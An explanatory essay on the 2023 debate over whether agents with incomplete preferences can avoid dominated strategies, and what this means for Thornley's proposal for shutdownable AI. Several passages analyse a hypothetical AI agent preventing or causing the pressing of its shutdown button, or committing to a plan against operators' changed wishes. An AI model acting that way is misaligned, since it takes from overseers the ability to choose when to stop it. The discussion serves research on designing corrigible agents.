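# Responses to Sami Petersen's argument that incomplete preferences need not be exploitable

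## June 2023: the argument that agents will complete their preferences

In June 2023, John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent that leaves some of its options unranked follows a worse strategy than it could. Sami Petersen replied at the end of August with *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Petersen claims that such an agent never foreseeably does worse by its own preferences if it chooses among its plans by a suitable rule, and that it can keep leaving those options unranked.

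The standard theory of rational choice describes an agent as a maximiser of expected utility. Such an agent assigns a number to every outcome and takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that this description fits exactly when the agent's preferences over lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) satisfy four axioms. One of these, completeness, requires that for any two lotteries X and Y, the agent considers X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X. An agent has incomplete preferences if, for some pair, it neither prefers one lottery to the other nor judges them equally good.

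An agent that has to choose between two options can still have incomplete preferences, as the philosopher Elliott Thornley explained in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. The first is indifference, which any improvement to one option breaks. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer one of them if a dollar is added to it. The second is a preferential gap, a lack of preference that survives a small improvement to one of the options. An agent with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may well remain undecided if a dollar is added to the egg. Completeness rules out preferential gaps.

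The usual argument against gaps in an agent's preferences is that they can lead it to follow a dominated strategy, which is a plan whose result the agent disprefers to the result of another plan open to it. Writers on AI have long argued that any agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to follow such a strategy. Philosophers test such claims with money pumps. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defines a money-pump argument as one showing that an otherwise rational agent who violates some requirement would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it faced.

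The most important money pump here is the single-sweetening pump, in which the agent misses a gain. Call the egg A, the album B, and the egg with an extra dollar A+. The agent prefers A+ to A but cannot compare B with either. It starts with A, may swap A for B, and may then swap B for A+. If it ends with A, it has erred, because it could have had A+. In the single-souring pump, the second swap instead gives the agent A−, the egg minus a dollar, and the agent errs if it makes both swaps. An agent that refuses every swap it does not positively want avoids the error in the souring pump but makes the one in the sweetening pump.

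### Why anyone wanted an agent with gaps

Thornley's proposal to use gaps as a safety measure may have taken the dispute beyond decision theory. His entry on the shutdown problem won the largest prize in a research contest, $16,000, according to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023). The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, neither prevents nor causes the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

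Thornley's later post *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) shows the difficulty with a short proof. To be useful, an agent whose job is to make money must prefer a long run in which it makes two dollars to an equally long run in which it makes one. If its preferences are complete, any lack of preference between two options is indifference, which any improvement to either option turns into a preference. The agent can therefore be indifferent between a short run, in which the button is pressed early, and at most one of the long runs. If it is indifferent between the short run and the one-dollar run, it prefers the two-dollar run to the short one and has a reason to keep people away from the button. If it is instead indifferent between the short run and the two-dollar run, it prefers the short run to the one-dollar run and has a reason to get the button pressed.

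Gaps remove both reasons. In his contest entry, Thornley proposed that designers train agents to have a gap between every pair of courses of events in which the button goes down at different times, while keeping their preferences among courses of equal length. The structure is the same as in the egg and album example, with the one-dollar run as A, the two-dollar run as A+, and the short run as B. Anything that pushes agents to close such gaps therefore threatens the proposal. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who was a contest judge along with Wentworth, called the entry "a great start" but wished that it had explored in much more depth what follows from violating the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

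### The committee and its vetoes

Wentworth had once defended agents with gaps. In *Why Subagents?* (2019) he drew an agent's preferences as a set of points joined by arrows, where the agent prefers one option to another exactly when a path of arrows leads up to it. If the arrows never run in a circle, nobody can charge the agent for going round and round. Some pairs may have no path between them in either direction, and Wentworth read this as a disposition to keep whatever one has. His agent turns down mushroom pizza when it holds pepperoni and turns down pepperoni when it holds mushroom. An indifferent agent would swap back and forth as long as the swaps were free. (Thornley works with another reading, on which an agent without a preference sometimes takes one option and sometimes the other.)

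Wentworth showed that such an agent behaves like a committee whose members each have an ordinary utility function and a veto. If one member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms, plain cheese scores (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1), and a pizza with both toppings (1, 1). The committee accepts a change if it lowers neither score. It will move from plain cheese to anything and from either single topping to both, but never from pepperoni to mushroom or back. The same construction works for any preferences without cycles over finitely many options, though some need more members. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences.

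Financial markets were his main example. Traders compete away every chance of a sure profit, so it is very hard to extract money from a market. But in general no single utility function describes what the market as a whole will accept, because its response to an offer depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which depends on the path the market has taken. Wentworth was still making this point in 2022, when he said on the podcast AXRP (episode 15) that a system can be inexploitable without having an equivalent utility function if its preferences can depend on the path.

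Soares argued that an agent can have something wrong with it even if nobody can take money from it. Suppose two traders each have a veto. One offer would gain the first trader $3 and cost the second trader $1, and another offer would do the reverse. Each trader vetoes the offer that would hurt them, so both offers fail. If they had agreed beforehand to let both through, each would have been $2 better off. Traders who care about money therefore have good reason to make that agreement, and once they do, the market no longer behaves like a committee with vetoes. The 2019 model allowed direct trades of goods but left out contracts. Wentworth wrote in 2023 that "Nate convinced me that it's wrong". Neither man developed the point for more than a year. Thornley's contest entry made Wentworth want to work it out.

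### The pizza contract

*Why Not Subagents?* puts its two authors in the place of the committee. They must share one pizza, and their utilities are these:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Two people share a pizza, and from time to time someone offers to replace it with another, chosen at random. They accept if both prefer the new pizza, and otherwise one of them vetoes the trade. This veto rule is myopic because they only compare the offered pizza with the current one and ignore any later offers.

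Both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom. John blocks any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any move from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair therefore has no preference between anchovy and either of the other two. Giving unranked toppings the same utility does not solve this, because mushroom and pepperoni would both equal anchovy and so equal each other, even though both men prefer pepperoni.

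Before any offers arrive, John and David can sign a contract. John gives up his veto on mushroom-to-anchovy trades, and David gives up his on anchovy-to-pepperoni trades. The pair now rank all five options, from best to worst, as sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. They trade some mushroom for anchovy and some anchovy for pepperoni. If the two amounts of anchovy are equal, they end up with less mushroom and more pepperoni, which suits them both.

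This example uses the post's utilities and rules, but the other numbers are worked out here. The pair start with mushroom or anchovy, with probability 1/2 each, and receive a single offer of anchovy or pepperoni, again with probability 1/2 each. If both keep their vetoes, they switch from mushroom only when offered pepperoni, and they never switch from anchovy. They end with mushroom a quarter of the time, pepperoni a quarter and anchovy half, which gives David an expected utility of 2.25 and John 1.75. If both drop their vetoes, they accept whichever pizza is offered, so they end with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half, which gives David an expected utility of 2.5 and John 2.

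The balance was lucky. If pepperoni makes up three quarters of the offers, the unconditional contract turns a lot of anchovy into pepperoni and very little mushroom into anchovy. David's expected utility falls from 2.375 under the vetoes to 2.25, so he will not sign. Wentworth and Lorell's remedy is to randomise the contract. Once both men have signed, a random draw determines which vetoes lapse, with probabilities that keep the overall frequency of anchovy unchanged. Here John's veto should always lapse, which adds anchovy with probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. David's should lapse with probability 1/3, which removes anchovy with probability 1/2 × 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/8. Anchovy stays at one half, all the mushroom becomes pepperoni, and each man's expected utility is 1/8 higher than under the vetoes.

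| Share of pepperoni offers | Vetoes | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David | John |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Both stand | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| 1/2 | Both lapse | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 3/4 | Both stand | 1/8 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 2.375 | 1.875 |
| 3/4 | Both lapse | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 3/4 | John's lapses, David's lapses with probability 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 2 |

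The gain here differs in kind from the one in the single-sweetening pump, where the agent could have had A+ for certain by making two trades in a row. The pizza pair get only one offer, and if they hold mushroom when pepperoni turns up they take it at once, so they miss no chain of trades. They pass up a better lottery instead. The contract can also leave one of them worse off on the day. If the pair start with anchovy and pepperoni arrives, David may end with 2, whereas his veto would have kept him at 3. He signs because he does not yet know which pizza they will start with or which they will be offered. "Dominated" here therefore means dominated in expectation, judged beforehand with known probabilities.

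### From pizza to a general claim

Wentworth and Lorell presented their argument as an intuitive sketch and hoped that someone else would make it rigorous. It concerns any system that is in one of finitely many states and accepts a trade exactly when it prefers the new state. Its preferences are *strongly incomplete* if it prefers some state A+ to another state A and has no preference between a third state B and either of them. Mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy fit this pattern, as do Thornley's two long runs and his short one. Strong incompleteness thus amounts to having at least one preferential gap, ignoring how small the improvement from A to A+ has to be.

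The first step generalises the contract. With probability *p* the system acquires a preference for B over A, and with probability *q* a preference for A+ over B. The frequency of B rises continuously with *p*, falls continuously with *q*, and has its original value when both are zero. If setting both to 1 makes B rarer than it was originally, *p* can stay at 1 while *q* is lowered. At *q* = 0 B would be too common, so some value in between restores the original frequency. If setting both to 1 makes B too common, *q* can stay at 1 while *p* is lowered in the same way. In either case, B is as frequent as before and some probability has moved from A to A+. In the pizza example, three quarters of the offers were pepperoni and anchovy became too rare, which is why John's veto lapsed for certain and David's only a third of the time.

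The second step shows that preferences without strong incompleteness amount to a utility function. Put each state in its own group, then keep merging groups that have no preference between any of their members. When no more groups can be merged, any two that remain must have a preference between some member of one and some member of the other. Suppose x is preferred to y, and let x′ be another member of x's group. If there were no preference between x′ and y, then x′ would be unranked against both x and y while x was preferred to y, which the assumption rules out. Nor can y be preferred to x′, because x would then be preferred to x′, and their group has no internal preferences. (This inference requires transitivity, which holds when preference means a path of arrows.) So x′ must be preferred to y. Repeating the reasoning shows that every member of one group is preferred to every member of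 the other. The groups can therefore be put in order, and each state's utility is the position of its group.

With only cheese, mushroom, anchovy and sausage on the menu, for instance, the pair's preferences give utilities of 1, 2, 2 and 3. Once pepperoni is added, no such assignment works. The same reasoning covers the randomised contract. Two times in three, David's veto survives and the pair still will not trade anchovy for pepperoni or the reverse. But mushroom now ranks below both, so anchovy and pepperoni can be given the same utility. Economists would expect a utility maximiser to trade freely between options of equal utility, and this pair will not. Wentworth and Lorell treat the difference as harmless, since an agent that requires a tiny inducement before it trades would behave in the same way.

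The last step of the argument is that only utility maximisers are stable. A system with strongly incomplete preferences has an incentive to change, because an improving contract or commitment is available to it. A system without them is a utility maximiser, so it has no such incentive. Wentworth and Lorell do not say which completion a system with many gaps will reach. They regard that as a bargaining problem among the members, and they hold that, if the members can sign any contract, only a breakdown in bargaining would leave the system with a dominated mix. They summarise their argument as "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization".

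This step moves from a fact about lotteries to a prediction about agents, and it requires more assumptions than the other two. The members must be able to bind themselves to the contract, and they must already be using the myopic veto rule, because the contract improves on that rule's results.

### What the authors conceded, and what they concluded for AI

Wentworth and Lorell saw several of the difficulties. The most awkward one concerns foresight, because John and David ignore the future when they trade but consider only the future when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell call this inconsistent myopia. They defend the assumption for cases in which something far-sighted, such as a designer, natural selection, or a neural network's training procedure, shapes a short-sighted agent in advance. The alternative, making John and David far-sighted throughout, changes the argument in other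 ways.

Suppose that offers took the form "your mushroom for my anchovy" and that the neighbourhood were full of vegetarians eager to swap sausage pizza for mushroom. John and David would then want mushroom for what they could trade it for, even if they didn't much care to eat it. The argument would have to use these instrumental values in place of the plain utilities. A mushroom pizza loses instrumental value as the time left for trading runs out, or when the pair learn that there are fewer vegetarians nearby than they thought, so a contract that fixes a ranking would soon be out of date. The members would probably have to commit to a policy that specifies what to do as circumstances change. Instrumental values also matter for an unresolved problem in the first step, where moving probability from A to A+ may change which states the system later reaches. Wentworth and Lorell expect this change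 to be favourable on balance once instrumental values are counted, but they do not prove it.

The argument also assumes that both members expect the same offers. If David thinks pepperoni will be common and John thinks it will be rare, there may be no pair of probabilities that both find attractive. Members with different beliefs can bet with or insure each other, and the post suggests that this might restore the result, but it doesn't show how.

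The post drew an optimistic conclusion for economists. If a market really has no single utility function, its traders are leaving mutual gains unclaimed, and someone could earn a share of those gains by arranging the contracts. The conclusion for AI safety, under the heading "So much for that idea", was pessimistic. Wentworth explained how the argument applies in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* (October 2023). Let A and A+ be outcomes in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and B one in which somebody does. An agent with the preference gaps that Thornley wants will pay to turn A into A+ but will not pay to move between pressed and unpressed. It can still commit itself both to turning A into B and to turning B into A+, with probabilities chosen so that the button is pressed exactly as often as before. The agent then gets more of A+ and less of A by getting the button pressed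 in some cases and keeping it unpressed in others. A commenter under the post explained that this is harmful because the button is meant to let people choose when to press it, and keeping the total unchanged does not help if the agent has done the choosing.

*Why Not Subagents?* meant that safety researchers could not rely on incomplete preferences to keep an agent shutdownable unless they found a way around its argument. Thornley tried to get around it that summer with the Caprice Rule, and Petersen with Dynamic Strong Maximality. Both are rules for choosing among whole plans.

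## Summer 2023: Thornley and Petersen answer that planning ahead is enough

In the comments under *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objected that Wentworth and Lorell had considered only one way for an agent with preferential gaps to choose. Their committee follows the myopic veto rule, which leads to a dominated strategy in the single-sweetening pump, as Thornley had pointed out earlier that year. But an agent with the same preferences could follow a different rule.

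Thornley's alternative is the Caprice Rule, named after a similar rule that Brian Weatherson proposed for agents with several probability functions. Suppose a set of utility functions represents the agent's preferences, as John's and David's do for the pizza pair. Under the rule, the agent never makes a sequence of trades if another available sequence has a result that scores at least as high on every utility function and higher on at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the sequences that remain.

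In the single-sweetening pump, the agent can keep A, trade it for B and stop, or trade it for B and then trade B for A+. Since A+ beats A on every utility function, the rule eliminates keeping A. The agent makes the first trade and ends with B or A+, and it prefers no other available option to either. A pair that holds mushroom accepts anchovy because it knows it can then trade anchovy for pepperoni. The pair never ends up with mushroom, so no contract can turn mushroom into pepperoni. In the single-souring pump, the rule eliminates the plan that ends in A−. An agent that has traded A for B must therefore remember that it once had A, and refuse to trade B for A−.

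One objection is that the Caprice Rule works only if the agent knows about the later trade. Thornley replied that an agent that foresees the trades can use the rule to avoid following a dominated strategy, while an agent that doesn't may keep A when it could have had A+, but never learns what it missed and so has no reason to change its preferences. Thornley also doubted that the second case counts as following a dominated strategy, any more than failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won does.

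A commenter pointed out that the second half of the dilemma also protects agents that almost everyone considers defective. A short-sighted agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay to trade through the cycle again and again, satisfying its preferences at every step. The commenter suggested that if such agents are rare, it is because something outside them penalises their losses, but found it odd that a process would optimise an agent hard against dominated strategies and still leave it short-sighted.

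### Trades that may never come

Wentworth's main complaint was that an agent can model the future and still not know which offers it will get. When someone offers John and David anchovy for their mushroom, for example, they do not know whether anyone will later offer pepperoni for anchovy. Wentworth suspected that the Caprice Rule relies on ways that small decision trees misrepresent real environments.

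Thornley extended the rule to cover chance. Suppose the agent thinks that, if it trades A for B, it will have a 0.5 probability of being able to trade B for A+. It predicts that it would accept that offer with probability *p*. Choosing B now is then equivalent to choosing the lottery 0.5*p*(A+) + (1 − 0.5*p*)(B). The agent trades if it prefers this lottery to A, and keeps A if it prefers A. If it has no preference, neither choice is dominated. The same method works for larger trees, where the agent predicts its later choices and uses those predictions to evaluate its earlier options.

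With the pizza utilities and *p* = 1, the trade raises David's expected utility from 1 to 2.5 and leaves John's at 2, so the pair accepts. If the chance of a pepperoni offer is below one half, John expects to lose by trading but David still expects to gain, so the rule permits either choice.

Wentworth's second worry was that the agent in all of Thornley's counterexamples was indifferent between keeping its gaps and filling them. He took this as a sign that many trades had zero probability in the small trees, since an agent loses nothing by acquiring a preference about a trade that has no chance of coming up.

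Thornley explained the indifference differently but accepted that it was a problem. An agent that prefers x to y has a reason to resist a change of mind, because afterwards it would choose y. An agent with a gap between x and y has no such reason, since a new preference would only make it choose something it already finds acceptable. Thornley's contest entry had called this "a serious limitation". Tim L. Williamson had offered a possible remedy, arguing that filling some gaps leads to choices elsewhere that look bad by the agent's current preferences, but the short version of the argument had not convinced Thornley. Another possible remedy was to train the agent to value its present pattern of preferences, but Thornley did not want to rely on that. The Caprice Rule therefore removes one pressure to fill the gaps but gives the agent no reason to keep them.

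### What counts as dominated

Another exchange in the same thread was about the meaning of "dominated". A commenter argued that one strategy dominates another if it does at least as well however the chance events turn out, and better in at least one case. By this test, keeping A looks like a mistake whenever an offer of A+ might follow B, because an agent that switches to B gets A+ if the offer comes and otherwise keeps B, which is no worse than A.

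Thornley replied that "no worse" covers two different relations. One lottery *statewise dominates* another if the agent likes its outcome at least as much in every state of the world and strictly more in some state. *Statewise pseudodominance* treats gaps as if they were ties, so it also allows states where the agent has a gap between the two outcomes. The lottery over A+ and B only pseudodominates A, and Thornley saw nothing irrational in declining it, because A may be better than B in some respect the agent cares about.

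He also showed that pseudodominance runs in a circle. A single coin is enough, although the commenter suspected that the example relied on switching states between comparisons:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| B for certain | B | B |
| First gamble | B− | A+ |
| A for certain | A | A |
| Second gamble | A− | B+ |

Each row pseudodominates the one below it, and the bottom row pseudodominates the top one. An agent that always preferred the pseudodominating option would have cyclic preferences, which would expose it to a much worse money pump.

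To show that a gap can survive the introduction of chance, Thornley described a person choosing between careers who cares about love and money but has no exact rate of exchange between them. Accountancy (A) scores 0 for love and 10 for money, accountancy with slightly better pay (A+) scores 0 and 11, and music (B) scores 10 and 0. The person prefers one option to another only if it does better both when love has a weight of 0.4 and money 0.6, and when the weights are reversed. The last two rows of this table are additions to Thornley's example:

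| Option | Love 0.4, money 0.6 | Love 0.6, money 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 |
| A+ | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| B | 4 | 6 |
| A+ with probability 0.1, otherwise B | 4.26 | 5.84 |
| A or B, with equal chances | 5 | 5 |
| A+ or B, with equal chances | 5.3 | 5.2 |

A small chance of A+ does not make the gamble better than A, because A is still better when money has more weight. The commenter was not persuaded, arguing that any agent with limited precision has small gaps of this kind and would do better by its own standards if it were more precise. Thornley answered that some agents may have gaps because there is no correct way to fill them.

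The commenter then admitted to having sometimes confused gaps with indifference, and tried a new pump. Before the single-sweetening pump begins, someone offers to complete the agent's preferences for a small fee. Suppose that otherwise the agent would make the first trade with probability *q* and then stop at B with probability 1 − *p*, so that it would end with A with probability 1 − *q*. A suitable completion would give the agent A+ whenever it would have ended with A, without changing how often it ends with B, so the agent should pay. This requires *q* to be less than 1, but the commenter soon saw that under the Caprice Rule the agent never keeps A in this pump. The commenter conceded that an agent following the rule is immune to money pumps and has nothing to gain from modifying itself, but added that its behaviour now looked like that of an agent with complete preferences.

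That concession may have gone too far. When the offer of A+ is uncertain, the Caprice Rule can permit the agent to keep A. Suppose that in the careers example, A+ is offered with probability one half. The person may keep A, switch to B and stay there, or switch to B and take A+ if it is offered, because none of these plans beats another on both sets of weights. Someone who tosses a coin between keeping A and staying with B has an expected score of 5 on both. Switching to B and taking A+ if offered would have scored 5.3 and 5.2. Compared with the coin toss, this plan shifts probability from A to A+, as Wentworth and Lorell described, and leaves B at one half.

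The agent can avoid the loss by including randomised plans among those it compares, because the rule then excludes the coin toss. But it still can't randomise among the permitted plans with just any probabilities. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* supports the stricter standard, arguing that a rational agent must prefer one gamble to another if the first gives the same chances, but of outcomes the agent prefers, even when comparing the gambles state by state doesn't settle which is better.

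### A designer who looks ahead for the agent

Wentworth and Lorell could answer Thornley's dilemma by pointing to their far-sighted designer. Thornley thought their result was interesting but different from the traditional coherence arguments, which were supposed to show that advanced agents would themselves see that only expected utility maximisers avoid dominated strategies. A designer who looks ahead can also decide to leave the gaps in the agent's preferences, and Thornley thought that people who want a shutdownable agent should do so. He accepted that training by gradient descent might make this difficult.

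Thornley also argued that a far-sighted designer does not always have a reason to fill the gaps in an agent's preferences. Suppose a short-sighted agent will meet one of two pumps, each with probability 0.5. In one, taking B allows a later trade for A+. In the other, taking A allows a later trade for B+. The agent can't tell the pumps apart when it makes its first choice, and it takes A with probability *p*. It follows a dominated strategy if it takes A in the A+ pump or B in the B+ pump. The probability of this is 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is 0.5 whatever *p* is, so committing the agent to A or to B doesn't change it.

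If the A+ pump has probability 0.6 and the B+ pump 0.4, the figure becomes 0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*). The designer can reduce it to 0.4 by making the agent always take B. Reducing it further requires an agent that looks ahead, and such an agent can use the Caprice Rule.

These numbers measure the probability of a dominated strategy, whereas Wentworth and Lorell compared the lotteries that an agent ends up with. The two measures can give different results. In the equal case, suppose the agent chooses A or B by a coin toss and then refuses the later trade, which it does not positively want. It ends with A half the time and B half the time. A designer could keep the coin toss but commit the agent to accepting whichever later trade appears. Half of the probability of A would then shift to A+, and half of the probability of B to B+, while the probability of a dominated strategy would stay at 0.5.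 The new agent also has complete preferences, with a utility of 0 for A and B and 1 for A+ and B+. Thornley's example therefore doesn't show that the designer has nothing to gain from completing this agent's preferences.

Two of Thornley's further points are stronger. First, committing the agent to one side of a gap also moves probability between outcomes that it cannot rank. If it always takes A, for example, it never gets B or A+, and the resulting mix is not clearly better than the old one. Second, a designer can also have reason to bind an agent whose preferences are complete. If giving up A for A− usually leads to A+, a short-sighted agent may do better if it is committed to making that trade. Thornley concluded that the post showed more about the value of commitments for short-sighted agents than about incomplete preferences.

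### Petersen's theorems

Petersen's post, *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned the informal case for planning ahead into theorems. It distinguishes forcing money pumps, in which the agent's preferences compel it to take a sure loss, from non-forcing ones, in which they only permit a sure loss or a missed gain. Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if it is immune to forcing pumps and *opportunistic* if it is immune to non-forcing ones. The single-sweetening and single-souring pumps are both non-forcing, so the relevant property is opportunism, which also implies unexploitability.

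Petersen starts from Strong Maximality, a rule for single choices that Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* for agents whose preferences may be incomplete and intransitive. The agent first eliminates every option to which it strictly prefers another. It then eliminates any option it considers exactly as good as an eliminated one, and repeats this step until there are no more to eliminate. If its preferences are transitive, the second step eliminates nothing, so the agent may choose any option that remains after the first. Bradley showed that the rule always leaves at least one option exactly when the preferences are Suzumura consistent, meaning that no cycle of "at least as good as" contains a strict preference.

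Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM) applies this rule to plans and adds a memory. A plan is permissible at a given point if (a) it is strongly maximal among the plans still open, and (b) no other such plan was more choiceworthy earlier. Write S(n) for the strongly maximal plans at point n, and n₀ for the start. The rule can then be written as follows:

p is permissible at n if and only if p ∈ S(n), and there is no q ∈ S(n) such that q ∈ S(n₀) and p ∉ S(n₀).

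The single-souring pump shows what (b) adds. After swapping A for B, the agent can keep B or take A−, and it has no preference between them, so both satisfy (a). But at the start, when A was available, the plan leading to B was acceptable and the plan leading to A− was not, so (b) excludes A−. Petersen's summary says the rule avoids plans that another currently acceptable plan strictly dominated earlier. That is slightly loose, because A dominated A−, and A is no longer available. In the single-sweetening pump, the plan of keeping A fails (a) at the start, so DSM and the Caprice Rule agree.

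The theorems cover different ways of planning. A *naive* agent picks an acceptable plan, takes a step, and then reconsiders. A *sophisticated* agent reasons backwards from its last choice, working out at each point what it would do later. When several options tie or are incomparable, it solves the rest of the problem separately for each and compares the solutions.

| Result | Type of agent | Situation | What Petersen proves |
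|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 2 | Naive | No chance events | Plans acceptable now stay acceptable, and plans acceptable later were acceptable before |
| Proposition 3 | Naive | Chance events whose probabilities do not depend on later plans | The same |
| Proposition 5 | Sophisticated | No chance events | The agent reaches an outcome that was strongly maximal at the start |
| Proposition 6 | Sophisticated | Chance events in general | A plan is permissible now exactly when its continuation is permissible later |

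Proposition 2 implies that a naive agent using DSM reaches only outcomes that were strongly maximal at the start, so it never ends up with an outcome worse than another it could have secured. Proposition 6 matters because a probability can depend on what the agent intends to do afterwards. For example, in some versions of Newcomb's problem, a predictor decides whether to fill a box by predicting what the agent will do after seeing its contents. Petersen also shows, in Proposition 4, that backward reasoning with Strong Maximality alone does not guarantee opportunism. A resolute agent, which chooses a plan at the start and keeps to it, needs no separate proof.

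Propositions 3 and 6 rest on two further assumptions. Material Planning is a rule for valuing a plan that specifies a response to each possible chance event. Preference Stability is the assumption that the agent's ranking of plans doesn't change as it moves through the tree. The theorems show that an agent with stable gaps need not lose by having them. Because they assume this stability, they don't address Thornley's worry that the agent has no reason to keep its gaps.

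Petersen has continued this work in *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, and lists the article as forthcoming in the journal *Theory and Decision*. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, the article characterises the most permissive preference-based choice rule of its kind for agents with incomplete but transitive preferences.

### Where Petersen locates the mistake

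When a reader asked where Wentworth and Lorell's argument fails, Petersen replied in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that it relies on two assumptions about how the agent chooses. First, the agent looks only one step ahead and treats any later choice as though it led to some default outcome. Second, it leaves its current default only for something it strictly prefers. An agent with the same gaps in its preferences can avoid dominated strategies by planning differently, so "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization" does not follow.

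Wentworth and Lorell had openly stated the veto rule and discussed its short-sightedness. Petersen's theorems refute the general slogan, but they do not settle what happens to short-sighted agents shaped by a far-sighted process.

The reader also raised Wentworth's complaint about decision trees. Petersen answered that the proofs do not depend on the size of the tree, the number of options or the probabilities. They apply whenever some tree faithfully represents the agent's problem and the agent chooses by the right rule. An agent that has never considered a later offer may still miss A+. Petersen attributes this to the agent's lack of knowledge, since an agent indifferent between A and B could make the same mistake. Petersen's reply answers the charge that the results hold only in toy examples, but it does not show that a real agent could represent its situation accurately enough to use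 the rule.

### Should past options matter?

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* objects to any rule that takes past choices into account. Gustafsson holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach, not on those it passed up earlier. Suppose two agents both hold B and can swap it for A−. The Caprice Rule and DSM allow the swap for an agent that has always held B but forbid it for one that gave up A to get B, even though the two agents have the same preferences and the same options.

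Thornley replied that the past matters very little here. The agent has no preference between B and A−, and its earlier plan only breaks the tie. DSM likewise never requires an agent to choose against its preferences. Agents with cyclic preferences are in a worse position because, although they too can escape their money pump by sticking to a plan, at some point they must take B when they would rather have A−. The commenter who had argued about dominance did not see why choosing against a present preference would be a drawback, since resolute agents do so in Newcomb's problem and profit from it.

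Thornley's answer shows that the memory does not make the agent worse off by its own preferences, but someone who accepts Gustafsson's principle can still object that the past should not break ties either. This objection applies only to the single-souring pump. In the single-sweetening pump, on which Wentworth and Lorell built their case, the agent rejects A because A+ is still available later, so it needs foresight but not memory.

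## Late 2023: whether Petersen's agent acts as if its preferences were complete

An agent that follows DSM does not lose by having incomplete preferences, but perhaps only because it acts as if they were complete. If enough choices made it act like an agent with complete preferences, Thornley's proposal would gain nothing from the incompleteness. Petersen raised this worry in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* and called it trammelling, meaning that the set of permissible options shrinks through repeated choice. An option is permissible if the agent's rule allows it, and mandatory if the rule allows nothing else.

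### Petersen's case that the gaps survive

Petersen's answer depends on what the agent knows about its decision tree. If it knows the tree, or has probabilities for the forms the tree might take, Petersen relies on a conceptual argument written with Eric Chen. It starts from Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, those they make mandatory, and those the agent actually makes. Petersen and Chen imagine a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up. But it picked its direction arbitrarily, so walking towards the hay doesn't make choosing the hay mandatory.

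Similarly, an agent that refuses A− in the single-souring pump has lost nothing that its rule allowed at the start. Later decisions don't change this, because a plan specifies a response to every contingency the agent foresees. On this view, any narrowing an observer sees was already part of the initial choice of plan.

The argument does not cover an agent that meets a choice to which it had assigned no probability at all, a condition Petersen calls unawareness. Suppose the agent swaps A for B, expects no further choices, and then discovers that it can swap B for A−. It never faced A, A− and B together. Petersen extends DSM to such cases with Global-DSM, a rule under which the agent never takes something if it knew that it could have had something better before. The agent therefore always keeps B, although it has no preference between B and A−. Petersen counts this as trammelling.

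Petersen then proves limits on trammelling in trees without chance events. Under Proposition 7, no trammelling occurs if the unforeseen branches lead only to outcomes the agent already knew were available, because an outcome that was acceptable among all the original ones is still acceptable among whichever of them remain.

If new outcomes do appear, the limit depends on what Petersen calls comparability classes. The agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but no two from different classes. Its choice is guaranteed to stay arbitrary among at least the best outcomes from each class. For example, an agent that could shut down at any of three times and can compare only runs of equal length has three classes. However many new outcomes appear, Global-DSM never makes it favour the best run of one length over the best run of another.

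This bound requires comparability to be transitive, which rules out some ordinary cases, such as the full pizza menu, where sausage is comparable with both anchovy and mushroom but those two are not comparable with each other. Thornley's agent meets the requirement by design, because it has a gap between every pair of runs that differ in length. Petersen left the combination of unawareness and chance events for later work, and told readers to judge the conceptual argument as an argument, not a formal result.

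### Wentworth's reply: the completion happens at the start

Wentworth replied in the comments after a couple of months. He tentatively thought that Petersen's definition of trammelling made the results true but not useful. As he understood DSM, the agent somehow picks a permissible plan at time zero and then behaves as though it had complete preferences consistent with that plan. On this reading, the rule "just frontloads all the trammelling" rather than preventing completion.

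Wentworth thought Petersen's treatment of plans defined the problem away. He compared it to granting that an agent's preferences will become complete over time, but denying that this is trammelling because nobody knows in advance which complete preferences the agent will acquire. He also appealed to the usual meaning of "trammelling", but the term had no usual meaning because Petersen had coined it.

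For shutdown, Wentworth cared about what the agent does, not what it might have done instead. Suppose one permissible plan leads to someone pressing the shutdown button and another leads to nobody pressing it. When its designers turn the agent on, it picks one plan and then ensures that plan's result, even if its operators change their minds. Such an agent is not shutdownable, however arbitrary its first choice was.

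Petersen agreed that permissibility is not enough for shutdownability, but denied that the agent acts as if its preferences were complete. An agent choosing from A, A+ and B may pick B. This does not reveal a strict preference for B over A+, because the agent might pick A+ if it faced the same three options again. Treating the choice of a plan as a single choice at time zero does not change this, because the set of permissible plans is no smaller at that moment.

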